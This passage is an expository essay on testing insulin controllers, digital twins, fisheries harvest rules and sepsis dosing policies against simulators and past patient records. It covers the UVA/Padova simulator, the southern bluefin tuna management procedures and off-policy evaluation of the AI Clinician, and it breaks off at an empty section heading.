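The 2008 simulator produced too little hypoglycaemia (glucose below 70 mg/dL), the main immediate danger of too much insulin. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* (Resalat et al., 2019) gives this as the reason for the 2013 revision. Over 48 hospital stays, half of them under closed-loop control, real patients had 37 low-glucose events after meals or overnight, while the best-matching patients in the 2008 version had 19 when given the same meals and insulin. Underestimating hypoglycaemia can make a controller that overdoses insulin look safe.

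Part of the trouble was in the uptake equation. In the 2008 version, insulin's effect X had the same strength whether glucose was high or low. Experiments on people with type 1 diabetes had shown that insulin becomes more powerful once glucose falls far enough. Dalla Man and colleagues therefore added a term:

uptake = (V₀ + V₁X(1 + r × risk)) G₂ / (K + G₂)

The risk term is zero while glucose is at or above the patient's usual level. It grows as glucose falls below that level and stops growing at 60 mg/dL, and r sets its weight. Varying V₀, V₁ and K in the old equation would have created patients who were more or less sensitive to insulin, but none whose sensitivity rose during hypoglycemia.

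The 2013 version also added glucagon, a hormone that raises low blood sugar by making the liver release glucose. The glucagon response weakens over years of diabetes, so the team gave each virtual patient a duration of illness. The team also lowered the patients' average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, closer to the targets in recent trials, and discarded any with implausible bodies.

The evidence for the new insulin term was thin. Dalla Man and colleagues fitted a simplified model to data from 32 people whose blood glucose had been deliberately lowered, using the readings down to 60 mg/dL and predicting the rest. The predictions were lower than the measurements, as the team expected, because the simplified model left out the body's defences against low glucose. But a model that exaggerated insulin's effect would also have predicted values that were too low.

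### The 2014 comparison with patients

Visentin reports a more demanding test of the simulator, first published in 2014. Kovatchev and colleagues had said in 2009 that the simulator could reproduce glucose traces from trials, including moderately low glucose levels that researchers had induced in adults, but they gave no figures. Visentin writes that nobody had previously validated the simulator against clinical-trial data from people with type 1 diabetes. By then, 32 academic groups had used the 2008 version, according to Dalla Man and colleagues.

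The study used 24 adults from Charlottesville, Padova and Montpellier. Each stayed in hospital twice for 22 hours, once on their usual pump treatment and once with a closed-loop controller. During each stay they ate a dinner with about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with about 53, which gave 96 glucose traces in total. Staff took blood samples every 30 minutes after meals, or every 15 if low blood glucose was near.

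For each trace, the researchers gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and the same insulin at the same times. They then picked the virtual adult with the best fit:

fit = 1 − √( Σ(measured − simulated)² / Σ(measured − average measured)² )

A fit of 1 is perfect, and a fit of 0 is no better than a flat line at the patient's average. The table compares the best matches with the patients. Its last row gives the share of low readings for which the simulated glucose and its direction of change were accurate or harmlessly wrong.

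| Measure | Patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose events | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| High-glucose events | 72 | 67 | 61 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Low readings matched acceptably | – | 86.4% | 40.7% |

The revision clearly improved the simulator. Both versions matched more than 99% of readings acceptably at normal and high glucose, so an overall score would have hidden most of the improvement. The 2013 version now kept simulated patients at low glucose for too long, by a statistically significant margin. In a safety test, overestimating time at low glucose is better than underestimating it, although it could lead a developer to reject a good controller.

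Visentin concludes that the 2013 virtual adults are representative of real ones, but the method made a good match easier to find by choosing the best of 100 virtual adults after the fact. A match shows that at least one of them resembles the patient at that meal, not that the simulator could have predicted the trace or that lows are as common across all 100 as they are in patients.

The matches' carbohydrate ratio, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, also differed from the real patient's by 67% on average. Visentin attributes much of this to patients whose ratios were poorly chosen. When the researchers allowed only matches with similar ratios, they found none for eight traces, all of which contained episodes of low blood glucose.

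No single virtual adult could match the same patient's glucose after both dinner and breakfast. The study also replayed recorded insulin doses, so it tested the virtual body without a controller choosing the doses. With a controller running, a small error in simulated glucose would change the next dose, and the error might then grow or shrink.

### From one meal to a whole day

The 2008 and 2013 versions had trouble with breakfast because a virtual patient's body worked the same way all day, so identical meals produced identical glucose curves. Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA had accepted both versions only for simulating a single meal, and that simulations of several meals would not be realistic.

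Visentin next fitted the model to 141 records of about 20 hours each, from 47 people with type 1 diabetes. The model fitted well only when digestion speed could vary between meals and insulin sensitivity could differ between breakfast and the rest of the day. In another 20 people, who ate identical test meals, sensitivity was on average lowest at breakfast, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Visentin sorted these people into seven daily patterns of sensitivity and assigned one pattern to each virtual patient, in the same proportions.

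*UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes a new version of the simulator that includes this variation. The new version also adds the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose towards morning, along with faster insulins and new models of sensor and finger-prick errors. The seven patterns come from data on 20 people, so rarer patterns are probably missing.

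Some studies don't use the newest version. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* (2022) used the latest commercial release, which still lacked daily variation in insulin sensitivity. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022) points out that the simulator also lacked exercise, which is why Visentin had removed the exercise periods from the 47 people's records. Resalat and colleagues built a separate simulator that includes exercise, using data from 20 patients. A report that a controller passed in the simulator therefore means little unless it names the version and the scenario.

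### What credibility rules ask

The FDA's guidance on simulations in device submissions, which Pathmanathan's presentation explains, recommends this kind of precision. A developer first states the question and the model's context of use, meaning its role in answering that question. The developer then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision relative to other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision could do. If the risk is higher, the developer should have stronger evidence that the model is right.

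The guidance dates from 2023, but its logic fits the 2008 decision on whether a controller was safe enough to try on a few volunteers. That decision relied almost entirely on the simulator, because the controller had not yet been tested any other way. The possible harm was limited, though, because clinic staff could watch the volunteers and treat low blood sugar.

Cobelli describes a later, more demanding use, in which simulations supported a request to let people choose insulin doses from a Dexcom G5 glucose sensor without a confirming finger-prick. The simulations combined 200 virtual bodies with 100 patterns of behaviour, such as alarm settings, to make 20,000 cases. Another 20,000 cases represented people who have trouble noticing low blood sugar. The FDA approved this use of the sensor in 2016.

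A wrong answer here could hurt people at home with nobody watching, and the result depended on a model of behaviour as well as one of the body. The rule of three turns a run of trials without failures into an upper bound on risk. For 40,000 cases without a failure that bound would be tiny, but it would apply only to the simulator, and any process the simulator lacks would be missing from every case.

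### Digital twins

Unlike the simulator's virtual patients, who represent no specific person, a digital twin models one particular system, such as a single patient, and is kept up to date with measurements from it. The US National Academies, in their 2023 report on digital twins, also require that a twin can make predictions and inform decisions, and they treat the two-way exchange between the model and the real system as central. By this definition, a model fitted once to a patient's old records is not yet a twin, although developers often call it one.

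UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026) describes a six-month trial of digital twins with 72 people who already used automated insulin delivery. Participants could try a decision on their twin before making it, and the system adapted its recommendations as their data came in. Time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 72% to 77%, a gain of a little over an hour a day. These are before-and-after figures, so they include any benefit from the extra attention a trial brings.

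*A digital twin enhanced decision support system* (Builes-Montaño et al., 2025) randomly assigned 28 people to either a mealtime dose calculator based on a twin or ordinary carbohydrate counting. After four weeks, the twin group had a 7% increase in time in range relative to the other group and about a third of its rate of lows. Yet the twin's forecasts were off by 19% on average after one hour and by more after that, when much of a mealtime dose's effect occurs. A rough model can evidently improve on a person's own estimate, at least over four weeks in a small group.

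*Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* (2026) reports on a digital twin for type 2 diabetes that the researchers retrained every week. They randomly assigned 19 adults to receive either daily text messages based on the twin or no messages, and found only trends towards more walking and better eating.

A digital twin that forecasts glucose well may still be useless for testing insulin doses. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained neural networks on the records of individual patients, 13 from a Manchester data set and 12 from the OhioT1DM data set. Such a network can forecast well by continuing the recent glucose trend and ignoring insulin. It can even learn that insulin raises glucose, because people take insulin when their glucose is high or rising.

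For forecasts two hours ahead, a rule that repeated the last glucose reading beat every network. Its typical error in the Manchester group was 58.9 mg/dL, against 64.2 for the best network. Training that network on longer forecasts narrowed the gap to about 1 mg/dL. Networks of other designs might do better, but the rule ignores insulin, so a good forecast score is little evidence that a model has captured insulin's effect.

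Ibrahim and colleagues then raised the insulin input by 2 to 15 units and recorded how each forecast changed. A network given insulin and meal data, but trained with no constraint on the direction of its response, predicted that each extra unit would raise glucose by 0.07 mg/dL in Manchester and 1.70 in Ohio. When training penalized responses in the wrong direction, the network instead predicted that each unit would lower glucose by 5.24 and 3.37 mg/dL, respectively.

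The penalised network was among the worst at forecasting the next reading, so a developer who ranked the networks by forecast error would probably have discarded it. The dose test is only a minimum requirement, because it checks the direction of the response but not its size. The Virginia and Padova simulator has the direction built into its equations, which is a good reason to prefer such equations for testing a controller, or at least to combine them with a network.

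### Models of the immune system

Insulin researchers can compare simulated and real glucose traces because they can measure glucose directly and often. The immune system is harder to model and to check. Böttcher, Fonseca and Laubenbacher note in *Control of medical digital twins with artificial neural networks* (2025) that differential equations do not easily capture the immune system, so they use agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals, such as cells, each follow their own partly random rules. They trained neural networks to control two widely used models of this kind and compared the networks with other control methods. They tested how well the networks could steer the models, without involving patients.

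Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to treat simulated sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. The controllers repeatedly adjust immune signals and receive a reward when the virtual patient recovers. They have not been checked against patient data comparable to the 96 glucose traces.

Such a check would be difficult to design. Because the models involve chance, the same virtual patient may live in one run and die in the next, while a real patient goes through the illness once. Researchers would therefore have to compare groups of patients, but many different sets of cell rules could produce the same death rate. A controller that changes several immune signals at once may also push the model into states for which no patient records exist.

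People had been injecting insulin for decades before the simulator appeared, and episodes of low blood sugar were common enough to expose the error in the 2008 version. A sepsis model, by contrast, could have an equally serious gap that nobody would notice until the first human trial. For now, such models are better suited to choosing laboratory experiments than to clearing a controller for use on patients.

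## Simulation against many rival models in fisheries

Developers of insulin controllers mostly rely on one detailed simulator, so a gap in it can affect every test. Fisheries scientists instead build several simulators with conflicting assumptions about the biology, and look for a harvest rule that does tolerably well in all of them. A harvest rule turns survey results into a catch limit. The method is called management strategy evaluation, and each simulator, called an operating model, is treated as the truth during a test.

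### How the test works

The scientists first fit each operating model to the historical record. The models differ on points that the record can't settle, such as how many young a small stock produces. The computer then generates a survey from the true number of fish in one model, with errors like those of real surveys. The harvest rule sets a catch limit from the survey alone. The computer removes that catch, lets the survivors grow and breed, and generates the next survey.

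After several simulated decades, the scientists record the total catch, how much the catch limit varied and how far the stock fell. They repeat the run many times with different random events, then move on to the next operating model. Every run tests the rule in a closed loop, whereas the comparison of the insulin simulator with 96 glucose traces did not test closed-loop operation.

The method grew out of the International Whaling Commission's search for a new way to set whale catches. Its earlier procedure required estimates of whale productivity that scientists could not agree on. From the late 1980s, competing teams submitted rules for setting catches, and the Commission's scientists tested them over a simulated century, including cases with biased whale counts and incomplete catch records. The Commission accepted the resulting procedure in 1994 but kept its ban on commercial whaling,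 so it has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch.

### Two models and three rules

A small example shows why the scientists don't simply pick the rule that does best in the likeliest model. Suppose a stock of s thousand tonnes grows each year, before fishing, by

r s (1 − s/100)

In two operating models, an unfished stock settles at 100. The growth rate r is 0.4 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, and nobody knows which is right. If a rule takes a share u of the stock every year, the stock settles where growth equals catch, at s = 100(1 − u/r). The largest sustainable catch is 10 a year in the first model and 5 in the second.

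The table shows the results of three rules. The sliding rule sets the catch at 20% of the stock when the stock is 50 or more, and at a proportionally lower percentage below that, for example 12% at a stock of 30.

| Rule | r = 0.4: stock | r = 0.4: yearly catch | r = 0.2: stock | r = 0.2: yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 20% | 50 | 10 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| Always take 12% | 70 | 8.4 | 40 | 4.8 |
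| Sliding, up to 20% | 50 | 10 | 33 | 4.4 |

Taking 20% is ideal in the productive model but eventually destroys the stock in the other. Taking 12% gets at least 84% of the possible catch in both models, though it is not the best choice in either. A manager who cared only about the average long-term catch would need to be more than 75% sure of the productive model to prefer 20% to 12%, and would still be accepting up to a one-in-four risk of losing the fishery.

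The sliding rule does well without anyone knowing which model is right, because it takes a smaller share as the stock falls. In the less productive model it leaves fewer fish than the 12% rule, so the choice between them depends on how much the manager values a larger stock. If the survey overestimates the stock by 25%, the 12% rule actually takes 15%, and the less productive stock settles at 25 instead of 40. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2016), in *Management strategy evaluation*, stress that the method's usefulness depends on how well the tests represent uncertainty.

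### A rule for southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna can live for more than 40 years and have only one known spawning ground, south of Java. By 2011, fishing had cut the spawning stock to about 5% of its unfished level, according to the *Report of the Sixteenth Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (2011) of the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). The Commission sets an international catch limit, which was then 9,449 tonnes a year.

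Its scientists built a grid of 320 operating models by combining five assumptions about how well a depleted stock breeds, four natural death rates for young fish, four for ten-year-olds, two versions of the catch-rate record, and two assumptions about which ages that record represents. They drew 2,000 starting points for simulated futures from this grid, favouring the combinations that fitted past data better.

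They adjusted each candidate rule until 70% of the simulated futures reached 20% of the unfished spawning stock by 2035. This tuning stops a rule from looking better merely because it allows less fishing. Barnes, Hillary and colleagues (2011), in *Results of the performance of MP1*, then tested one tuned rule on further models that were "hidden" from it. The committee did the same with a second rule. Each rule did better than the other on some tests, so the committee combined them into the Bali Procedure, which averages two proposed catch limits.

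The first proposal follows the trend in adult numbers over seven years. A rise of 5% a year raises the proposed limit by 15%, and a fall of 5% a year lowers it by 7.5%. The second proposal compares adult numbers with a target and young fish with their historical average. It multiplies its target catch by 0.68 if young fish are 20% below average, but by only 1.05 if they are 20% above. This makes the procedure more cautious when breeding goes badly.

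The table gives results for the settings the Commission adopted in October 2011, which allowed the limit to change by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time.

| Test | Chance of reaching 20% of unfished by 2035 | Median spawning stock in 2025, relative to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 70% | 3.1 times |
| Half the expected young fish for four years | 67% | 2.4 times |
| Catch rates change less than the stock does | 50% | 2.9 times |
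| Catch rates 50% too high for five years | 48% | 2.8 times |
| Catch rates 35% too high from 2008 onwards | 47% | 2.8 times |
| A more pessimistic version of the catch-rate record | 35% | 2.5 times |

The procedure coped better with a real shortage of young fish than with misleading catch rates. In its worst test, it missed the target in about two-thirds of the simulated futures, although the stock usually still grew. The combined rule beat each of the rules it was built from on nearly all the tests where that rule did worst. According to Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015), in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, no rule for an internationally managed tuna stock had previously been evaluated so comprehensively.

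### What later assessments found

The stock has recovered, apparently much faster than projected. The original target was to reach 20% of its unfished level by 2035, and the 2011 projections gave it less than a one-in-four chance of being above that level in 2022. The 2023 assessment estimated 23% for 2022, and CCSBT reports 28% from the 2026 assessment, with a plausible range of 21% to 37%.

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Since 2017 the scientists have measured total reproductive output, which gives older fish more weight in breeding than the old measure did. On the new measure they put the low point, in 2009, at 10% (CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025)). A rise from 10% to 28% is a 2.8-fold increase over 17 years, while the median projection was a 3.1-fold increase over the 14 years to 2025. The comparison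 is rough because it mixes measures and assessments, but it suggests that the stock grew at about the projected pace or a little more slowly. The 2011 models therefore seem to have forecast growth better than their apparently low projections of the stock's level would suggest.

The recovery alone doesn't show that the stock needed this rule, because the 2011 report projected that the median stock would have reached 20% in 2024 even if the catch had stayed at 9,449 tonnes. The rule's main contribution was letting fishing expand during the recovery. The catch limit more than doubled, to 20,647 tonnes for 2024–2026, and reported catches stayed below the limit every year from 2017 to 2024.

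The Commission also did not follow one fixed rule throughout. *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)* (2015), a New Zealand government summary, records that the Commission did not fully implement the first increase that the Bali Procedure called for. In 2019 the Commission replaced the procedure because the aerial survey that supplied the count of young fish had ended the year before. The new Cape Town Procedure is meant to give the stock a 50% chance of reaching 30% of its initial reproductive output by 2035, and the Commission now expects the stock to reach that target by 2028.

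The good outcome for the tuna is encouraging evidence for the method, but it comes from a single history of one stock. Such an outcome was likely under most of the 2011 models, so it does little to show which model was right or how the rule would have performed in the bad futures.

### When data leave the tested range

Simulation tests provide little evidence about conditions they did not cover, so fisheries bodies attach "exceptional circumstances" clauses to their rules. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) describes the three steps used for southern bluefin tuna. Scientists check each year whether the stock, the fishery or the data differ substantially from the assumptions used in the tests. If so, they judge how severe the problem is, and then decide whether to change the rule's recommendation. Declaring exceptional circumstances starts a review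 but does not automatically suspend the rule.

For the data that feed the rule, the tested range is usually the band that contained 95% of the simulated values. *A Check of Operating Model Predictions from the Viewpoint of Implementation* (Takahashi and Itoh, 2025) compared recent data with the bands projected in 2019. If scientists check three independent series a year, at least one will fall outside its band in about one year in seven even when the models are right, which is a false alarm. A poor model can also go undetected if its bands are so wide that data rarely fall outside them.

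In 2025 two national teams disagreed about the 2024 value of an index based on the catch rates of Japanese longline vessels, which the procedure uses to track the stock. Takahashi and Itoh found that the value "barely lies within" the band and saw no exceptional circumstances in the rule's data. Preece and colleagues considered it an exceptional circumstance or on the edge of one. They pointed out that the vessels now fish in fewer places, so a statistical model has to estimate catch rates for the rest, and that the model had predicted high rates where nobody had fished. The resulting value was the highest since 1969 and the main reason the rule recommended a larger catch.

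In 2026 the scientific committee declared the high catch rate for 2025 an exceptional circumstance, but it left the recommended limit for 2027–2029 at 23,647 tonnes, the largest increase that the rule allows. It considered the risk low because the index's trend was positive. That argument is weak by itself, since a faulty index could produce both the positive trend and the high reading. The decision has better support from the 2026 assessment, which put fishing pressure at about 55% of the level associated with the maximum sustainable catch, and from genetic sampling, which found a number of related fish in the expected range in 2025.

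Losing data can also take a rule outside the conditions it was tested in. The Cape Town Procedure estimates the number of two-year-olds by gene tagging, in which scientists take tissue from live fish, release the fish and later look for the same DNA in the catch. The Commission cut funding for the tagging in 2024, and its scientists declared the change an exceptional circumstance in 2025. Preece and colleagues recommended developing and testing a new procedure if the cuts continued. An insulin controller would need similar retesting if its manufacturer switched to a sensor that took fewer readings.

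Other fisheries have adopted the same kind of check. For example, ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna, evaluates exceptional circumstances for North Atlantic albacore (ICCAT, 2026).

### Rules learned by reinforcement learning

People designed the tuna rules and used simulation to tune them. Reinforcement learning can search a much larger set of rules. In an early simulation of a fishery with three interacting variables, a neural network learned a rule that was more profitable and more sustainable than any policy of constant fishing mortality. Such policies are a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they take the same share of the stock however far the stock has fallen.

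*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger comparison than earlier work, testing neural networks against both constant fishing rates and "precautionary" rules. Precautionary rules allow no fishing below one stock level, full fishing above a higher one, and a rate that rises with the stock in between. The simulated fish resembled walleye, a North American freshwater species, and produced large numbers of young only in occasional years.

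*Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule Design in Complex Fishery Settings*, the Quantitative Fisheries Center's briefing on the version of the study published in 2025, reports that the networks did no better than the classic rules for total yield or steady catches. Managers with those aims can therefore keep a rule that people can read and check. The networks did better when the aims were more complex. In a fishery managed for trophy-sized fish, giving the policy the average weight of the fish as well as their abundance also helped.

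Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, in *MOOR*, learned a policy from past records, which avoids experimenting on a real stock. They generated 50 steps of catch and fishing effort from a known model, estimated its four parameters from those records and computed a policy from the estimates. In one of three cases, three of the estimates were about 10% off, but the errors largely cancelled out in the predicted catches. The resulting policy still earned about 97% as much in the true model as one computed with the correct values.

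That test favored the method because the true model had the same equations as the learned one and the training records contained no noise. The study shows that a policy can tolerate modest parameter errors, but it does not show that a policy would work if the learned model's equations misdescribed the biology.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven approaches on an even simpler fishery, with one stock and a known growth formula. With the formula, researchers can calculate a near-optimal rule and measure how close each approach comes to it. This works well for comparing learning methods, but it leaves out the disagreement between models that makes real harvest decisions difficult.

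All of these reinforcement learning results come from simulation alone. A sensible next step would be to freeze a learned rule and test it on operating models not used in its training, as Barnes and colleagues did with a tuna rule.

### A process that every model leaves out

The main objection to management strategy evaluation is that all the operating models may omit the same process. Using many models does little to prevent this. The 320 tuna models differ in parameter values and in how they treat the data, but they share most of their equations, so a process missing from those equations is missing from all 320.

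The tuna fishery suggests how this could happen. A 2006 review found that fishers might have substantially under-reported their catches for the previous 10 to 20 years. All models that treated the reported catches as accurate would have been wrong in the same way. Tests allowed for unreported catches only after somebody had discovered the problem.

A much more detailed simulator doesn't remove the objection. In *Using feedforward neural networks to represent ecosystem dynamics for bioeconomic analysis* (2023), Ni, Sandal and colleagues trained fast neural networks on the output of a large model of the Nordic and Barents Seas, partly because field data were scarce. They acknowledge that an ecosystem's past states cover only a small fraction of its possible future states. Their networks can reproduce the processes in the large model but cannot learn any that it lacks.

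Defenders of the method can reply that a test can include an effect without identifying its cause. Warmer water, disease or a shortage of prey could each reduce the number of young fish, and the test that halves their number for four years covers some of the harm from all three. The Bali Procedure did well in that test because the aerial survey showed the shortage and the rule cut catches in response. Feedback can correct for many causes that nobody has modelled, as long as their effects appear in the data soon enough.

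This reply fails when the missing process distorts the data. When Barnes and colleagues made catch rates misleadingly high for five years, their rule treated the increase as real growth and raised catches. Its estimates stayed too high after the catch rates returned to normal, and its chance of meeting the target fell below 50%. An exceptional-circumstances check might detect a large distortion, but probably not one that stays within the 95% band. Detection may also come late, because southern bluefin tuna don't breed until they are at least eight years old, so breeding could fail for several years before the spawning stock shrinks.

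Defenders can also point out that managers have to set a catch limit somehow, and that a single best model would omit the same process and test fewer alternatives. This is a good argument for using many models instead of one, but not for treating a 70% chance of recovery in the models as a 70% chance in the sea. A separate team could bring the two closer by building operating models with different equations, which would probably reveal more than adding parameter values to the same grid.

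## Judging a controller from past patient records

A simulator leaves out any process that nobody has thought to model, but records from real patients contain its effects. Hospitals already hold many such records. But they show what happened under the doctors' decisions, and a controller's developer wants to know what would have happened under different ones.

Much of the work on this problem concerns sepsis, a response to infection that damages organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The records are useful because doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, so similar patients received different doses.

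### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a dosing policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without taking new actions. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and summarised 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, at each step. A clustering program sorted the summaries into 750 groups, which served as the possible patient states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.

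The team counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, ignoring moves that occurred fewer than five times. These frequencies formed a crude simulator of intensive care. The team set a reward of 100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, discounted by 1% per step, and used the simulator to compute the best action in every state. They repeated the process with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound on patients held back from training.

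The final test used 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome. The median score was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. On average, the policy would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and it would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

These scores are easier to judge as death rates. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which gives an average reward of 67 before discounting and about 57 after 18 discounted steps. That agrees with the doctors' score. On the same scale, a patient certain to survive scores about 84, so the AI policy's score implies that almost nobody would have died. According to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments for sepsis had failed to reduce deaths for 10 to 15 years. Such a large gain from giving two familiar treatments differently is a reason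 to doubt the estimate.

The paper also reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened in either direction. This pattern could appear even if the recommendations were worthless, because the size of the gap partly reflects how sick the patient was. A recovering patient needs no vasopressor, the policy recommends none, and the patient usually lives. A very sick patient receives high and changing doses, which are hard for any rule to match, and often dies.

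### Weighting the records that agree

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under an old one. The AI Clinician's scores came from a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, set out the standard formula. The weight of patient i is a product over all the steps k in that patient's record:

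wᵢ = ∏ π(aₖ | sₖ) / b(aₖ | sₖ)

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, b(a | s) is the probability that the doctors chose it, and Gᵢ is patient i's total reward. Suppose the policy always recommends a dose that doctors gave to one in five similar patients. A patient who received that dose gets a weight of five, to stand in for the other four, who get a weight of zero.

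Multiplying the weights across steps can leave few or no usable records. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 18 four-hour steps, only one record in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, will match throughout, so a collection of 17,000 would probably contain none.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of zero by treating the policy as if it followed its own recommendation 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the 24 remaining actions. If doctors were equally likely to choose the recommended action or the one they took, each disagreement would divide a record's weight by about 2,400. In the example, 17,000 records would contain about one with a single disagreement and ten with two. The record with one disagreement would have more than 200 times the combined weight of the ten, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on one patient. Most patients survive, so that patient probably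 did too, and the policy would score close to the maximum.

Evaluators can measure this problem with the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

A hundred equally weighted records have an effective sample size of 100, but that falls to about 1 if a single record carries nearly all the weight. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), a commentary co-written by some of the AI Clinician's developers, reports that one sepsis policy had an effective sample size of only a few dozen from 3,855 patients.

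Sun and Tang found a more extreme case. They gave a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, so their scores can be read as survival percentages. Doctors scored 94.09 and one learned policy scored 96.88, which would nearly halve deaths. But the policy's score had an effective sample size of 2.19, from about 2,750 test records. Across all their candidate policies, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew.

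### Predicting the outcome instead

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need records that match from start to finish. The evaluator trains a function, Q(s, a), to predict a patient's total future reward if the patient receives action a in state s and the new policy makes every later decision. For each recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

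where γ is the discount factor and π(s′) is what the policy would do next. The doctor may have done something else at that point, in which case the function relies on other patients who did receive the policy's choice. Repeated training carries information about deaths and survival back from the ends of records to their beginnings. The evaluator then averages the predictions over the patients' starting states.

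Every record contributes, so the estimate is usually steadier. But it depends on the function's estimates for actions that doctors rarely took, and a policy trained on the same records may favour actions that look better in those records than they really are. For the policy with an effective sample of 2.19, fitted Q-evaluation gave 94.55, barely better than the doctors. A disagreement of that size between two methods is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both methods use the same records and can inherit the same bias.

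### What the doctor saw and the record omitted

Both methods assume that the records include every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If one is missing, the estimate is confounded.

Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but 100 of them are sicker, which doctors can see at the bedside. Whether or not they receive a certain drug, 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others will die. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. Among the 100 treated patients 34 die, and among the 100 untreated patients 16 die, so the drug appears to double the death rate even though it has no effect. Importance sampling would predict 16% mortality for a policy of never giving the drug, when the true figure is 25%. Using a million records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

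Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found this bias in learned policies, which avoided aggressive treatment because the patients who receive the most treatment are also the most likely to die. They developed a method to reduce the bias, but no method can fully adjust for a factor nobody recorded. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as rarely true.

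### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) started from this result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and took it as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the scoring.

The developers responded in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug policy can be scored only on patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They saw no sign that the AI policy benefited in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their explanation of the no-drug score is right, but it implies that a policy can score well because of which patients are kept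 in its evaluation. The high recommended doses show that the AI policy was not effectively a no-drug policy, but they don't show that the patients with the largest weights were as sick as the rest, which the developers could have checked directly.

Jeter and colleagues also argued that a policy can avoid being penalized for hard cases if its recommendations differ from what the doctors did, since those records then carry almost no weight. The reply was that such records provide little evidence about either the policy or the doctors, regardless of which was right. That is true, but the policy then remains largely untested on the patients for whom a new approach matters most.

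Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician from the records of 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, so that they could look at individual recommendations. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum. The developers of the AI Clinician objected that this was a different model and that one hand-picked patient proves little. They also found the case strange, because the patient's doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. These objections are fair. The example shows that the general method can score well and still give alarming advice, but not that the AI Clinician would have given that advice.

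The critics had a weaker case for basing rewards on blood pressure as well as survival. The developers pointed out that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements can reduce long-term survival.

Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the table of moves between states fitted the data. The developers used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. The match is close, but it tests the table only under the doctors' policy. Two models of duck survival can likewise fit data from years of constant hunting and still give different predictions for survival when the season closes.

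The developers added that they had restricted the AI to fairly common choices. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But 5% is low for a policy that makes many decisions in a row. If doctors agree with the AI 5% of the time at each step, two consecutive recommendations match what they did in one record out of 400.

The reply described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing, which the team later began at the bedside.

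### Errors in the timing

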